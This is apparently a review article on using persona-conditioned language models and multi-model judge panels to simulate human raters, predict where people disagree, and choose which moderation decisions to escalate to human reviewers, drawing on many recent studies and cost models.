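Taday Morocho, Cima and colleagues (2026) tested fuller descriptions in *Assessing the Reliability of Persona-Conditioned LLMs as Synthetic Survey Respondents*. They took 31 questions and about 2,350 American respondents from the World Values Survey, an international survey of beliefs and attitudes, and described each respondent by up to eight traits, including age, education, religion, income and ethnicity. They then compared the model's answers with and without the description.

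The descriptions made almost no difference overall. Llama-2-13B gave the respondent's exact answer 37.0% of the time without a description and 36.6% with one. Qwen3-4B did so 39.1% of the time without a description and 39.8% with one. Random guessing would score 27.3%. Neither change was statistically significant. A few questions accounted for most of the effect, including one about confidence in the United Nations, where descriptions helped both models choose the exact answer.

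Here too, the models matched White respondents better than Black ones by default, by 4 to 5 percentage points, but the descriptions slightly narrowed this gap instead of widening it. Lutz and colleagues' survey results differ even more from those of Occhipinti and colleagues, because Black personas came closest to the real answers and White personas were furthest away. The harm to Black raters may therefore be specific to judgments of offensive language, where models seem to predict that minority groups will take more offence.

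The largest changes in the World Values Survey study tended to be in small groups, where it's hard to tell a real effect from chance. For example, the descriptions improved accuracy by 2 to 3 points for the 45 respondents with the least education. Both models are also small, and Llama 2 dates from 2023, so a current model might make better use of the eight traits.

### What a person's past ratings add

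Labels might fail because models haven't learned how demographics relate to judgments. If so, training on human ratings should help. Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Beyond Demographics* by training Llama 3 8B to predict each person's rating of a text, using five combined datasets with 147,297 ratings by 2,614 people. One version of the model received only the text. Others also received the rater's demographics (age, gender, race and education), an arbitrary ID number identifying the rater, or both.

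When the test used new texts but raters who were already in the training data, demographics improved the predictions somewhat. The rater's ID number improved them much more, because it let the model learn each person's habits from their other ratings. Adding demographics to the ID number made no substantial difference.

When the test used raters the model had not seen, adding demographics barely improved predictions over using the text alone. A developer who wants to simulate the public also has to predict the judgments of unfamiliar people. If the model had learned how older women tend to judge comments, for example, it could have applied that to an older woman whose ratings it had never seen.

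Orlikowski and colleagues then found out why demographics had helped with familiar raters. The gains were mostly for people whose combination of traits was unique in the test data. If only one rater is an Asian man in his sixties with a graduate degree, that description works like an ID number. There was no consistent gain for combinations that many raters share.

Models with rater ID numbers also came closer to the real distribution of ratings, especially on texts that people disagreed about. A developer with a regular group of raters could therefore predict how they would divide over a new comment, though those raters may not represent the public.

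Some studies have found that demographics do improve predictions. Orlikowski and colleagues cite an earlier one in which demographics helped and ID numbers made predictions worse. Xu, Derricks and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling Annotator Disagreement with Demographic-Aware Experts and Synthetic Perspectives*, got better results by building demographics into the design of a model. Their model contains several specialised subnetworks, called experts, and uses information about the rater to choose two or three of them for each prediction. On a dataset of 107,620 comments and 17,172 raters, it predicted toxicity ratings more accurately than every competing model for every demographic group. A fine-tuned Llama did better than their model at predicting safety ratings for chatbot conversations, where demographics were only weakly related to the ratings.

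Xu and colleagues' model receives both the rater's identity and their demographics, so its success could come from either. Identity is a less likely explanation for the toxicity result, because only 40% of the raters overlapped between training and testing, compared with 85% to 92% in the other datasets. Demographics plausibly become useful when a model has thousands of raters to learn from and the groups differ, but this supports training on many human ratings rather than adding a label to a prompt. When Xu and colleagues prompted Llama 3.3 70B with demographic personas, its errors on politeness and on doctors' communication with patients were larger than those from always predicting the average rating. Its errors on the other three tasks were smaller than that baseline's.

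### Too far apart or too close together

Exaggerated differences between groups are more misleading when personas also vary too little within each group, because a slight tendency among people then looks like a reliable difference. In Occhipinti and colleagues' data, Black raters gave ratings about 0.28 points higher than White raters on the five-point offensiveness scale, while the gap between the instruction-tuned personas was about 0.42 points. The standard deviation within each group might be 1 point for people and 0.5 for personas, which is within the range found in the survey simulations. In that case, if ratings follow a bell curve, a random Black person would give a higher rating than a random White person about 58% of the time, compared with about 72% for personas.

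Other personas, however, agree with each other too much. Piot and Parapar found that Llama's male and female personas agreed less than people did in the smaller model (a kappa of 0.26, compared with 0.65 for people) but more than people did in the 70-billion-parameter version (0.90). Longer prompts also increased agreement in the smaller model. Describing identity as something that shapes a person's values raised kappa to 0.58, and adding a history of encounters with demeaning language raised it to 0.94, presumably because the history pushed both personas toward the same verdict.

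*The Impact of Annotator Personas on LLM Behavior Across the Perspectivism Spectrum* (Sarumi, Welch and colleagues, 2025) also found too much agreement among personas. The researchers used Llama2-13B to imitate the six people who had labelled a set of tweets about Brexit, three of them Muslims or immigrants and three of them researchers with a Western background. Agreement (Krippendorff's alpha) was 0.35 among the people and between 0.55 and 0.81 among the personas, even at a high temperature. The model also confused the two groups. In one version, the persona described as a male Muslim migrant gave labels most similar to those of two of the Western researchers.

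Demographic personas therefore often, but not always, exaggerate differences between groups. The evidence for this is strongest for political attitudes and for instruction-tuned models judging offensive language. A different model size or a longer prompt can instead make the personas' answers nearly uniform. A developer can't detect either fault from those answers alone, and needs to compare them with real ratings from the groups concerned, using the same kind of text, model and prompt that the panel will use.

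## Whether persona divergence finds the cases people dispute

A panel that exaggerates some groups and flattens others could still be good at choosing comments for escalation. An error that affects every comment equally doesn't change their ranking. Personas defined by stances may also split on the comments people dispute. If the verdict on a comment depends on whether the judge puts preventing harm or protecting speech first, people with different priorities will probably disagree about it. They have less to disagree about when every stance leads to the same verdict.

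Some disputes do seem to arise this way. *JudgeProfile* (2026) examined pairs of responses on which 21 judge models (models that rate other models' answers) disagreed about the winner. Their agreement on these pairs was 49.8% overall but 84.3% on separate attributes such as harmfulness. Seven people showed the same pattern on 21 disputed cases, with 57.6% agreement overall and 92.8% on attributes. They mostly saw the same qualities in the responses but weighed them differently. Some disputes were still about important attributes themselves. When two models chose different winners, they agreed about factual accuracy only 64.2% of the time.

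### Comparing reasons as well as verdicts

Wawer and Chudziak built their escalation method on this idea. They instructed GPT-5.4-Nano, a small OpenAI model, to act as five personas, which emphasised protection from harm, cultural and situational context, the platform's community norms, free expression, and the law. Each persona voted to keep or remove the comment without seeing the others' answers. It also wrote a justification covering what the comment meant, which considerations mattered and how they conflicted.

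A program then scored how similar in meaning each pair of justifications was. Five personas form ten pairs, and Wawer and Chudziak averaged the ten scores. They counted an average of 0.72 or more as similar reasoning, because that threshold gave the best F1 on 200 other comments. They counted the verdicts as agreeing when at least four of the five personas voted the same way. These two thresholds sorted the 1,000 test comments into four categories:

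| Justifications | Verdicts | Comments | Average human disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similar | Agree | 41 | 0.59 |
| Different | Agree | 197 | 0.34 |
| Similar | Split | 127 | 0.81 |
| Different | Split | 635 | 0.73 |

Wawer and Chudziak propose automating decisions when the personas' reasoning is similar and their verdicts agree. Their main candidates for human review are comments with similar reasoning but split verdicts, where the personas seem to understand the comment the same way but differ in their priorities. When both the reasoning and the verdicts differ, they suspect that the comment is ambiguous or lacks context.

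The test was to find the quarter of comments with the most human disagreement. Wawer and Chudziak compared their method with six others:

| Method | Correlation with human disagreement | AUROC | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Panel's reasoning and verdicts combined | 0.41 | 0.72 | 0.59 |
| Classifier trained on 200 human-rated comments | 0.43 | 0.73 | 0.56 |
| Difference between justifications | 0.38 | 0.68 | 0.51 |
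| Variety of meaning in ten answers from a single model | 0.35 | 0.67 | 0.51 |
| Vote entropy | 0.34 | 0.66 | 0.50 |
| Consistency of ten answers from one persona | 0.31 | 0.64 | 0.49 |
| One persona's stated confidence | 0.26 | 0.61 | 0.47 |

Vote entropy measures how evenly the panel's votes divide. *Can We Trust This Evaluation?* (2026) points out that when only two verdicts are possible, ranking comments by entropy gives the same order as ranking them by the size of the minority.

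The combined method did better than every method that used no human ratings, and about as well as the trained classifier. With 250 comments to find among 1,000, an AUROC has a margin of error of roughly ±0.04, so the difference between 0.72 and 0.73 could easily be chance. The combined method's lead over vote entropy is more likely to be real.

The result also held with other models. F1 was 0.57 with Claude 4.5 Sonnet and 0.58 with MiniMax M3, in both cases at least 0.07 higher than when using only the difference between justifications. When Wawer and Chudziak gave all five personas the same prompt and varied only the random seed, F1 fell to 0.50. Escalating every comment would score 0.40, so the different stances account for about half of the panel's improvement over that baseline. Removing the harm persona lowered F1 to 0.53, and removing the free-expression persona lowered it to 0.54.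 Adding a procedure persona and a victim-focused persona to the original five raised it only to 0.60.

### A panel that splits on most comments

The panel's five keep-or-remove votes split three to two, the closest possible split, on 762 of the 1,000 comments. The other 238 reached at least four-fifths agreement.

The panel split three to two on 76.2% of comments, more often than five random members of the public would be expected to. If a share *p* of the public would remove a comment, the chance that five random people split three to two is 10*p*²(1 − *p*)². This peaks when *p* is one half, so even if every comment divided the public exactly in half, five random people would split three to two on about 62.5% of them.

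The choice of stances probably explains this. On the comment about "these people", two personas voted to remove and two to keep, so the panel would split three to two however the fifth voted. If the harm and community personas usually lean one way and the free-expression and legal personas the other, most comments will divide the panel.

A developer who escalated every split would therefore send 762 comments to reviewers, and at least 512 of them would be outside the most disputed quarter. Vote entropy can't rank these comments against one another. If all 250 of the most disputed comments are among them, each ranks above the 238 comments on which the panel agreed and ties with the other 512. A tie counts as half a win, so AUROC would be (238 + 256) / 750 = 0.66, which matches the figure Wawer and Chudziak report. The panel therefore seems to have split on nearly all of the most disputed comments,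 but it also split on about three-quarters of all comments.

Escalating only the 127 comments with similar reasoning and split verdicts would greatly reduce the reviewers' work, but it would find at most 127 of the 250 most disputed comments (51%).

It isn't clear how Wawer and Chudziak turned the four categories into a score for ranking comments, and the categories alone don't seem to account for both of their main results. If the method escalated just those 127 comments, an F1 of 0.59 would require about 111 of them to be among the most disputed. If the other 139 most disputed comments were among the remaining splits, AUROC would be about 0.80, not the reported 0.72. The score probably also uses other information, such as the exact similarity of the justifications.

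The results on justifications seem to conflict. Human disagreement averaged 0.76 for comments with similar justifications and 0.64 for comments with different ones. Yet the baseline that treats different justifications as a sign of dispute had a positive correlation of 0.38 with human disagreement. Both results can be true only if the relationship changes direction along the similarity scale, so it is risky to apply the 0.72 threshold to another model or kind of content.

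People disagreed more about the comments in the category that Wawer and Chudziak would automate (0.59) than about those where the personas reached the same verdict for different reasons (0.34). The gap is uncertain because the category they would automate has only 41 comments. But five personas running on the same model can easily share reasoning that many people would reject, so their agreement on reasons is weak evidence that the public agrees.

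### What the scores mean for a reviewer

Many combinations of precision and recall give an F1 of 0.59. If the two are equal, the method escalates 250 comments, about 148 of which are among the most disputed. The other 102 are false alarms, and another 102 of the most disputed comments don't reach a reviewer.

On a live platform, a larger share of the flagged comments would probably be false alarms, because the test comments came from a hate-speech corpus in which people disagreed a lot. If only 200 of 10,000 comments on a platform were seriously disputed and the method's error rates stayed the same, it would find 118 of the disputed comments and raise about 1,330 false alarms, or about 11 for every dispute found. The real ratio could be lower, because ordinary comments about recipes or football are easier to judge than the test comments.

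However, the scores may understate how well the panel finds disputed comments. Most comments in the Measuring Hate Speech corpus have fewer than four raters, so chance partly determines which ones count as the most disputed. If 80% of people would keep a comment, three random raters disagree about it 48% of the time (1 − 0.8³ − 0.2³ = 0.48), compared with 75% for a comment that divides people evenly.

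Measuring the target better might therefore raise the panel's AUROC. Wawer and Chudziak acknowledge that they used one English corpus that may have been in the models' training data, didn't measure how much the results vary between runs, and didn't test the method with working moderators.

### Divergence that comes from the prompt

A prompt can produce sharp disagreement between personas whether or not the people they represent disagree. In *Probe What-If Worlds Before You Ship*, Zhu, Hou and colleagues (2026) simulated 800 professionals reviewing an AI assistant that screens patients for a clinical trial. The personas were split equally among oncology pharmacists, molecular specialists, research coordinators and clinical investigators, and all reviewed the same fictional patient. The assistant had marked the patient eligible, although a genetic test was still pending and the patient was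 taking a drug that the trial's rules excluded.

The personas then chose what the review should prioritise. With GPT-5.6-Sol, 99.5% of the pharmacists chose medication compatibility and all the molecular specialists chose genetic evidence. Most coordinators and investigators chose a complete eligibility check. Zhu and colleagues measured the link between profession and priority with Cramér's V, which ranges from 0 for no association to 1 for a perfect one. Cramér's V was 0.928 with the persona descriptions and 0.063 without them, when 58% to 63% of the answers in every nominal group favoured the complete check.

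The descriptions included professional responsibilities and review dimensions that the researchers assigned to each group, so the answers may have come largely from the prompt. Real pharmacists might well look at medication first, but Zhu and colleagues had no comparable human answers to show whether the professions differ this sharply. For each group, Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.7 Flash gave the same most common answer as the original model. This shows that three models respond similarly to the descriptions, which is weaker evidence than agreement with real reviewers would be.

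Moderation stances can work in the same way. Telling one persona to protect free expression and another to prevent harm partly tells the first to vote "keep" and the second to vote "remove". Their split is informative only to the extent that the comment's content can change how they vote despite those instructions.

The same personas can also give different answers when a different model simulates them. In another of Zhu and colleagues' studies, two versions of GPT-5.6 answered as the same 1,000 prospective customers of a remote inspection service. They chose the same price in 27% of matched cases. One version rated the service relevant to at least 97% of the customers in every scenario, while the other's figures ranged from 31% to 75%.

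Persona effects can be repeatable without being accurate. In *Personas with Attitudes*, Fröhling, Demartini and Assenmacher (2025) had two small models label 571 posts as toxic or not, using 1,000 short persona descriptions, such as a retiree in the Auckland suburbs. They also ran each model 1,000 times without a persona. Agreement with the human majority varied far more between personas than between the runs without one. When the researchers ran 90 of the personas another 30 times each, their ranking hardly changed, so the differences weren't random.

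This establishes that persona descriptions push a model in consistent directions. But Fröhling and colleagues measured that variety across the whole set of posts, and a panel of personas could vary just as much while disagreeing about posts that people don't dispute. They also report that persona effects matched some known differences between human raters. That supports the direction of the effects, but a developer choosing which posts to escalate needs to know which individual posts people dispute.

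### Disputes that a panel misses

Reviewers can dismiss a false alarm, but they won't see a dispute that goes unflagged because the panel agrees. *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026) gives an example. It compared 26 models with three human examiners marking Thai bar-exam essays. On the contested answers, one examiner gave marks of 1 to 2 and the other two gave 6 to 8. Twenty-two models gave marks in line with the higher ones, three were in between and only one came close to the lower marks.

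If a developer picked five of these models at random, at least four would agree with the higher marks about 85% of the time. Wawer and Chudziak's rule would count that panel as agreeing, although one of the three examiners would have nearly failed the answer. The usual summary scores can hide this. Two models correlated well with the stricter examiner overall, but only because they agreed with that examiner on the 12 answers nobody disputed.

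The models in that study had no personas. A model told to mark like the stricter examiner might have exposed the dispute, but the developer would have needed to know about that way of marking first. A panel of stances has the same limit, since it is best suited to finding conflicts between the considerations its designer thought of.

Using several models instead of one may not remove the blind spots they share. *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (2026) compared eight models' judgments with people's on whether an argument would change someone's mind. Cohen's kappa between models and people was between 0.08 and 0.18, barely above chance. The models agreed with one another considerably more than any of them agreed with people.

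### Asking what share of people would object

None of the six methods that Wawer and Chudziak used for comparison involves asking the model what share of people would remove the comment. The closest uses a persona's stated confidence, but that is confidence in the persona's own verdict. A model can state complete confidence that most people would keep a comment and still predict that 40% would remove it.

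A direct question needs one answer instead of five, and a percentage can separate comments that five votes would leave tied. A direct question also avoids building a particular conflict into the prompt. The developer can calculate the predicted variance from the percentage and escalate the comments with the highest variance.

Ni and colleagues tested how well models predict disagreement in 60 set-ups, which combined five model sizes, three approaches to reasoning, prompts with and without worked examples, and two ways of obtaining the predicted distribution (asking the model for percentages and sampling its answers repeatedly). The data were hate-speech labels, three kinds of emotion label and judgments of how helpful chatbot replies were. For comparison, they fine-tuned two much smaller language models on thousands of human-labelled texts.

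The table shows the correlation between predicted and human variance on random samples of 1,000 items, using stated percentages. The second column gives the range of averages across approaches to reasoning and examples. The third gives the best single result, which overstates the models' performance because it was chosen after testing. DeBERTa is one of the two small fine-tuned models.

| Task | Average for large models | Best large model | Fine-tuned DeBERTa |
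|---|---|---|---|
| Hate speech | 0.36–0.42 | 0.46 | 0.55 |
| Negative emotion | 0.24–0.36 | 0.44 | 0.53 |
| Positive emotion | 0.18–0.24 | 0.27 | 0.34 |
| Ambiguous emotion | 0.06–0.12 | 0.18 | 0.29 |
| Helpfulness of chatbot replies | 0.10–0.18 | 0.23 | 0.02 |

On hate speech, the direct question did about as well as Wawer and Chudziak's panel, whose correlation was 0.41. The two studies used different comments and slightly different measures of disagreement, so this doesn't show which method is better. But the direct question may be as good, and a panel is only worth the extra calls to the model if it does better.

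The results for chatbot replies are more discouraging because judging these replies is the closest task to reviewing AI outputs. The best correlation was 0.23, so the predictions explain only about 5% of the variation in human disagreement. Training on human labels didn't help there either. Hu and colleagues got much better results on the safety of chatbot conversations, so performance seems to depend heavily on what people are judging.

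Ni and colleagues also tested 200 strongly divided items per task, on which between a third and a half of the raters were in the minority. Stated percentages came closer to the human split than repeated sampling did in 98% of comparisons, but they were still poor. Without worked examples, ordinary models that reasoned step by step were off by 19 to 24 percentage points on average. Always answering "50%" would be off by at most 17 points on these items, though it wouldn't distinguish them from undisputed ones. The models were evidently predicting lopsided majorities, or the wrong majority, on many of the divided items.

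Models trained to reason on problems with checkable answers, such as mathematics, did worse still. They beat comparable ordinary models in only 18% of 50 comparisons on the divided items, and making them reason for longer rarely helped. Ni and colleagues read 40 cases in which DeepSeek's reasoning model and its ordinary model gave different predictions. In 85% of them, the reasoning model treated the labelling guidelines as if everyone would apply them the same way, while the ordinary model took people's different backgrounds into account. However, prompting ordinary models to think step by step improved their predictions on divided items in 70% of comparisons, so reasoning isn't harmful in itself.

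Worked examples improved results on hate speech but worsened them on chatbot replies. Larger models generally did better, but size helped less on divided items than in predicting the majority's verdict.

These models are from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may be better at putting uncertainty into numbers. *Rethinking Verbalized Confidence for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) found that asking models to state their confidence improved calibration on three benchmarks, and that it lowered accuracy in older models but not in the newest ones. There is also some evidence that models are less certain where people disagree more. In *How Do LLMs Understand Legal Philosophy?* (2026), models could answer "hard to say" to questions about court opinions, and they were less certain about the questions on which three human annotators agreed less.

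### Learning from past disagreements

DeBERTa's results suggest that a developer with thousands of comments, each rated by several people, should consider training a model to predict how much raters disagree. DeBERTa predicted the variance in ratings better than any of the large models on four of the five tasks, and it is far cheaper to run.

Researchers have also trained larger models to do this. In *Aligning LLM Uncertainty with Human Disagreement in Subjectivity Analysis*, Lu, Ji and colleagues (2026) train a model to give a label, a reason that mentions possible grounds for disagreement, and a confidence score. Part of the model's reward is 1 minus the gap between its confidence and the share of people who chose that label. If 60% of raters call a comment offensive, a model that answers "offensive" with a confidence of 0.6 gets the full 1 for this part, and a model with a confidence of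 0.95 gets 0.65. Lu and colleagues report that the model became less overconfident on borderline cases and did better on unfamiliar data.

Other methods leave the model unchanged and correct its output. *Human-Residual Steering* (Lyu, Do and Pergola, 2026) compared a small judge model's rating distributions with people's on 14 benchmarks, using a distance that is 0 for identical distributions and about 0.83 for distributions with no overlap. The uncorrected judge's average distance was 0.565. Spreading its probabilities more evenly reduced this to 0.476, and a standard correction fitted to human ratings reduced it to 0.377. The paper's own method, which learns from human ratings how to adjust the model's internal calculations for each item, reduced it to 0.352.

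Lyu and colleagues also re-tested a method from *Post-hoc alignment of LLM-judges to human judgment distribution* (Steindl, Voskarides and colleagues, 2026), which sorts items into three groups by how uncertain the judge is and trains a separate correction for each. It averaged 0.449, or 0.396 with a different form of input. The test wasn't entirely fair, because Lyu and colleagues applied the method to token probabilities, while Steindl and colleagues designed it for percentages that a model states in words.

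A correction can reduce the distance without making a judge better at finding disputes. In one benchmark on the consistency of summaries, about 85% of the human ratings were the top mark. The standard correction reduced the distance there from 0.772 to 0.209, but a model could achieve much of that reduction by learning that people usually give the top mark. Lyu and colleagues also found that their corrections transferred poorly between benchmarks, so a developer would need new human ratings for each kind of judgment.

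Wawer and Chudziak's 1,000 comments would be good for comparing a panel with the direct question. A researcher could ask GPT-5.4-Nano what share of people would remove each comment, rank the comments by predicted variance and see whether AUROC reaches 0.72. To match the panel's compute, the researcher could average the answers to five differently worded requests. If the panel still had a higher AUROC, its stances would add information that the model can't express as a percentage.

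## Whether disagreement is the right reason to call in a human

A simulated panel could predict human disagreement perfectly and still be a poor guide to which comments people should review. Reviewing a comment takes time and money, so it is worthwhile only if it is likely to prevent a mistake serious enough to justify them. The comments worth reviewing therefore depend on how serious each kind of mistake is, and they aren't necessarily the ones that divide people most evenly.

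### What a review is worth

A moderation system can leave a comment up, remove it or escalate it. Yadav (2026), in *Two Uncertainties Are Not One*, gives each action an expected cost. Let *p* be the chance that the comment is harmful. If a missed harm costs 5, leaving the comment up costs 5*p* on average. If a wrongful removal costs 1, removing it costs 1 − *p*. A review costs 0.5 whatever the comment turns out to be. Yadav takes *p* from the share of people who call the comment harmful, which gives these costs:

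| Share who call it harmful | Leave | Remove | Escalate | Saved by escalating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.25 | 0.95 | 0.50 | −0.25 |
| 10% | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 17% (one in six) | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.50 | 0.33 |
| 30% | 1.50 | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| 50% | 2.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 70% | 3.50 | 0.30 | 0.50 | −0.20 |

Leaving the comment up has a loss of 5*p*, removing it has a loss of 1 − *p*, and human review has a loss of 0.5. Review is therefore the best option when *p* is between 10% and 50%. It reduces the loss most when *p* is one in six, where the two automatic actions have equal losses. At an even split, removing the comment has the same loss as review, so the system can remove it without calling in a human.

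A developer who ranked comments by disagreement would therefore make poor choices about which to escalate. The variance is 0.21 whether 30% or 70% of people call a comment harmful, but escalating lowers the expected loss by 0.20 at 30% and raises it by 0.20 at 70%. Disagreement is the right signal only when the two mistakes are about equally bad, because the better automatic action then has its highest expected loss at an even split.

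Whether calling in a human is worthwhile depends heavily on who sets the costs. Bachar, Levi and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Performance Predictors*, estimated the cost of a moderation mistake from the customers a business would lose, and set the cost of a human review at about 0.64 of that. They tested GPT-4o-mini on texts from an OpenAI moderation dataset. Escalating cases based on each of three standard uncertainty signals sent 37% to 38% of them to review and cost $132 to $138 in total, compared with $127 for escalating none. Using a classifier trained to predict the model's mistakes sent 16% to review and reduced the total cost to $38. But these estimates price mistakes by the platform's losses, and the people a comment harms may value that harm very differently.

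A developer who doesn't want to assign a numerical value to harm can limit error rates instead. *When Surface Form Changes Moderation Decisions* (2026) allows the system to miss at most 5% of hateful posts and wrongly flag at most 10% of the others, then looks for the settings that need the fewest reviews.

Reviewers also make mistakes, which quickly reduce the value of escalation. *Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift* (Yu, Liu and Zhang, 2026) adds the expected cost of a reviewer's errors to the cost of the review. If the reviewer is right 90% of the time, escalation in the example costs 0.5 + 0.1 × (5*p* + 1 − *p*), or 0.6 + 0.4*p*. Escalation then lowers the expected cost only when *p* is between 13% and 29%, and by at most 0.17. If the reviewer is right 80% of the time, escalation never lowers the expected cost.

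### When a share of people isn't a chance of harm

It makes some sense to treat the share of people who object as the chance of harm when people disagree because they lack a fact. For example, a reviewer who could see the rest of the thread might find out who the comment's writer meant by "these people".

Escalation makes much less sense when people disagree about values. Suppose everyone understands a comment the same way, but one in six people consider it harmful and the rest don't. Whether the comment stays up or is removed, one group is wronged, and the loss is 0.83 on the scale above. A reviewer faces the same two choices and has no missing fact to discover. Since the review itself adds 0.5, the total loss is at least 1.33, and escalating a pure conflict of values never reduces it below the loss from deciding without a reviewer.

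Yadav accepts that an even split may reflect a conflict of values instead of a 50% chance of error, and treats escalation as passing the decision to someone with the authority to make it. That can be a good reason to involve a person, since people may accept a judgment about values more readily from someone accountable than from software. The cost model does not include this benefit.

Many disagreements in moderation data seem to be about where to draw the line between labels. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026) examined posts that some raters labelled "hate" and others "offensive". The raters had highlighted the words that justified their labels. Raters who disagreed had mostly noticed the same words, since the overlap between two raters' highlights, on a scale from 0 to 1, averaged 0.59 when their labels differed and 0.57 when they matched.

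This is a problem for Wawer and Chudziak's rule of prioritising comments with similar reasoning but split verdicts. If the personas do understand these comments in the same way, a reviewer has least to find out about them. When the same conflict recurs in thousands of comments, a platform would do better to settle it once in its policy than to let each reviewer settle it differently. Bachar and colleagues designed their system to make this distinction. The model can label a case as missing evidence, which sends it to a senior reviewer, or as not covered by the policy, which prompts a change to the policy.

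### Finding disputes and reducing costs

Yadav tested how far the two goals diverge, using 142,658 comments from Civil Comments and deliberately including many disputed ones. An inexpensive commercial model, anonymised as System One, gave probabilities as answers to ten yes-or-no questions about each comment. One question was whether the comment was toxic, and six were about types of toxicity, such as insults and threats. The other three were about sarcasm, coded language and whether the comment targeted a person.

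These answers provide two signals for choosing which comments to escalate. Native confidence uses only the main question and is low when the model's probability of toxicity is close to 50%. The spread across sub-questions is the model's average uncertainty about the six types of toxicity, so it is high when several of those probabilities are close to 50%.

The spread scored an AUROC of 0.75 at finding the quarter of comments with the most human disagreement, while the model's native confidence was no better than chance (0.46). For example, the model gave a 96% probability that "Thank you for clearly demonstrating your lack of a functioning brain" was toxic, but only 59% of people called it toxic.

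The order reversed when the goal was to reduce costs. The table shows the average cost over different escalation rates, using the same costs of 5, 1 and 0.5 as above.

| Which comments to escalate first | Average cost |
|---|---|
| The best possible choice | 0.417 |
| Those with the lowest native confidence | 0.504 |
| Those with the widest spread across sub-questions | 0.542 |
| A random selection | 0.546 |
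| Those with a corrected probability closest to 50% | 0.554 |

Native confidence achieved about a third of the possible improvement over random selection, and the spread achieved about 3%.

But native confidence did well partly by accident, because System One overestimated toxicity. When its probability was 50%, only about 24% of people called the comment toxic. That is close to 17%, where a review is most useful, so the comments the model seemed least sure about were often the right ones to escalate. When Yadav corrected the probabilities and ranked comments by their distance from 17%, the average cost was again 0.504. Ranking comments by how close their corrected probabilities were to 50%, the closest test of escalating the most divisive comments, did slightly worse than chance.

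Native confidence also reduced costs more than the spread did in 12 of 15 combinations of costs. The spread did better only when a missed harm cost just twice as much as a wrongful removal. A developer with well-calibrated probabilities doesn't need either signal. They can calculate the expected cost of keeping and of removing each comment, take the lower of the two, and escalate the comments for which that figure is highest.

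The spread's advantage at finding disputes also depends on the model. On 435 comments that all the models scored, the spread beat native confidence for System One (0.61 to 0.56) and for the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b (0.66 to 0.58). It did worse than native confidence for three specialist toxicity classifiers, including Google's Perspective (0.68 to 0.75).

The sample matters even more. On 7,599 comments from the Measuring Hate Speech corpus, the spread's AUROC fell to 0.52. Yadav argues this is because the sub-questions work only when they match what people disagree about, and questions about types of toxicity don't fit disputes over hate speech. The three questions about sarcasm, coded language and targets also scored only 0.52 on the original comments. Wawer and Chudziak's persona panel reached 0.72 on a different sample of the hate-speech corpus, so stances may suit that material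 better than a list of toxicity types.

Yadav didn't test personas, but the result about unequally harmful mistakes should still concern anyone who uses them. Even if better personas predicted disagreement more accurately, disagreement would still be the wrong thing to rank by when one of the two mistakes does much more harm than the other.

### Errors that a panel shares

Disagreement among personas also can't reveal an error they all make, such as misreading a joke in the same way. Personas that run on one model are especially likely to share errors.

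Ji (2026), in *More Debate, Same Evidence*, had GPT-5.5 Chat act as a skeptic, an advocate and a domain expert, who debated whether a piece of evidence supported a claim. The correlation between their errors was 0.52 for the skeptic and the advocate, 0.65 for the skeptic and the expert, and 0.86 for the advocate and the expert. Under a standard formula, *k* judges with an average error correlation of ρ provide about as much information as *k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)ρ) independent judges. The average here was 0.67, so the three personas provided about as much information as 1.3 independent judges. The debate may have raised these correlations, because the personas read one another's arguments.

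Rewriting the personas' instructions didn't solve the problem. Ji tried seven alternatives on 120 test items, and the panel got 49 of them wrong with every version, including the original. In 40 of those 49, the panel failed to recognise that the evidence supported the claim.

Different instructions can still add some independence. On one of Ji's datasets, the correlation between the skeptic's and the advocate's errors was only 0.29. *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* (2026) found that twelve different prompts produced less correlated votes than one prompt repeated twelve times on the same model. This is a reason to give personas different things to check rather than different identities.

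A panel's rate of agreement is weak evidence of its accuracy. In *Training-Free Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models via Persona Disagreement* (2026), panels of four personas on one model were unanimous on about nine in ten moral dilemmas, whereas Wawer and Chudziak's panel split on most of its comments. A developer can get almost any rate of agreement by changing the personas' descriptions and the task.

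### Panels of different models

Using several models is one remedy, and it works well for some tasks. Liu (2026), in *LLMs as a Jury*, had four models from different developers solve the same problems independently. They never all gave the same wrong answer to questions from two mathematics competitions, but they did so on 3% of graduate-level science questions and 14% of questions in a test of broad knowledge. Mathematical mistakes tend to produce different wrong answers, so they show up as disagreement. When the only options in moderation are "keep" and "remove", all the models that are wrong about a comment give the same verdict, so there is no disagreement if every model is wrong.

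*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) compared the judgments of nine models from seven families with those of 100 people per item. The task was to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. By the formula above, the nine models were worth only 2.2 independent judges. Their majority verdict differed from the human majority on 9.1% of the items where they were unanimous and 36.9% of the items where they split. Disagreement was therefore a useful warning, but escalating every split would send 681 of the 1,000 items to reviewers. That would catch about 251 of the panel's 280 errors and miss the other 29 or so, on which all the models agreed.

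Choosing the strongest models doesn't help much, because they tend to make the same mistakes. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) found that GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 picked the better of two responses about 92% of the time. But their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so the three together gave only as much evidence as 1.4 independent judges. On a safety dataset, their accuracy fell to 71% and the correlation was 0.60. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) had already found that more accurate models have more correlated errors, even when they come from different companies.

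Adding weaker models to a panel can be useful. When Hossain and colleagues added five small open-weight models to a panel of six strong ones, the effective number of independent judges rose from 1.9 to 3.8. The mixed panel's majority verdict was right 91.5% of the time, slightly less often than the three strong models' verdict (93.3%). A developer might therefore use weaker models to flag doubtful comments, but not count their votes in the verdict.

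Results on whether to mix model families are less consistent. In *Hidden Clones* (2026), the errors of models that interpret images correlated at 0.67 within families and 0.53 across them. In *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026), however, an auditor from a different family shared as many errors with the model it checked as an auditor from the same family did. A developer therefore has to measure the overlap in errors on comments that people have already judged.

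### Random audits and fixed rules

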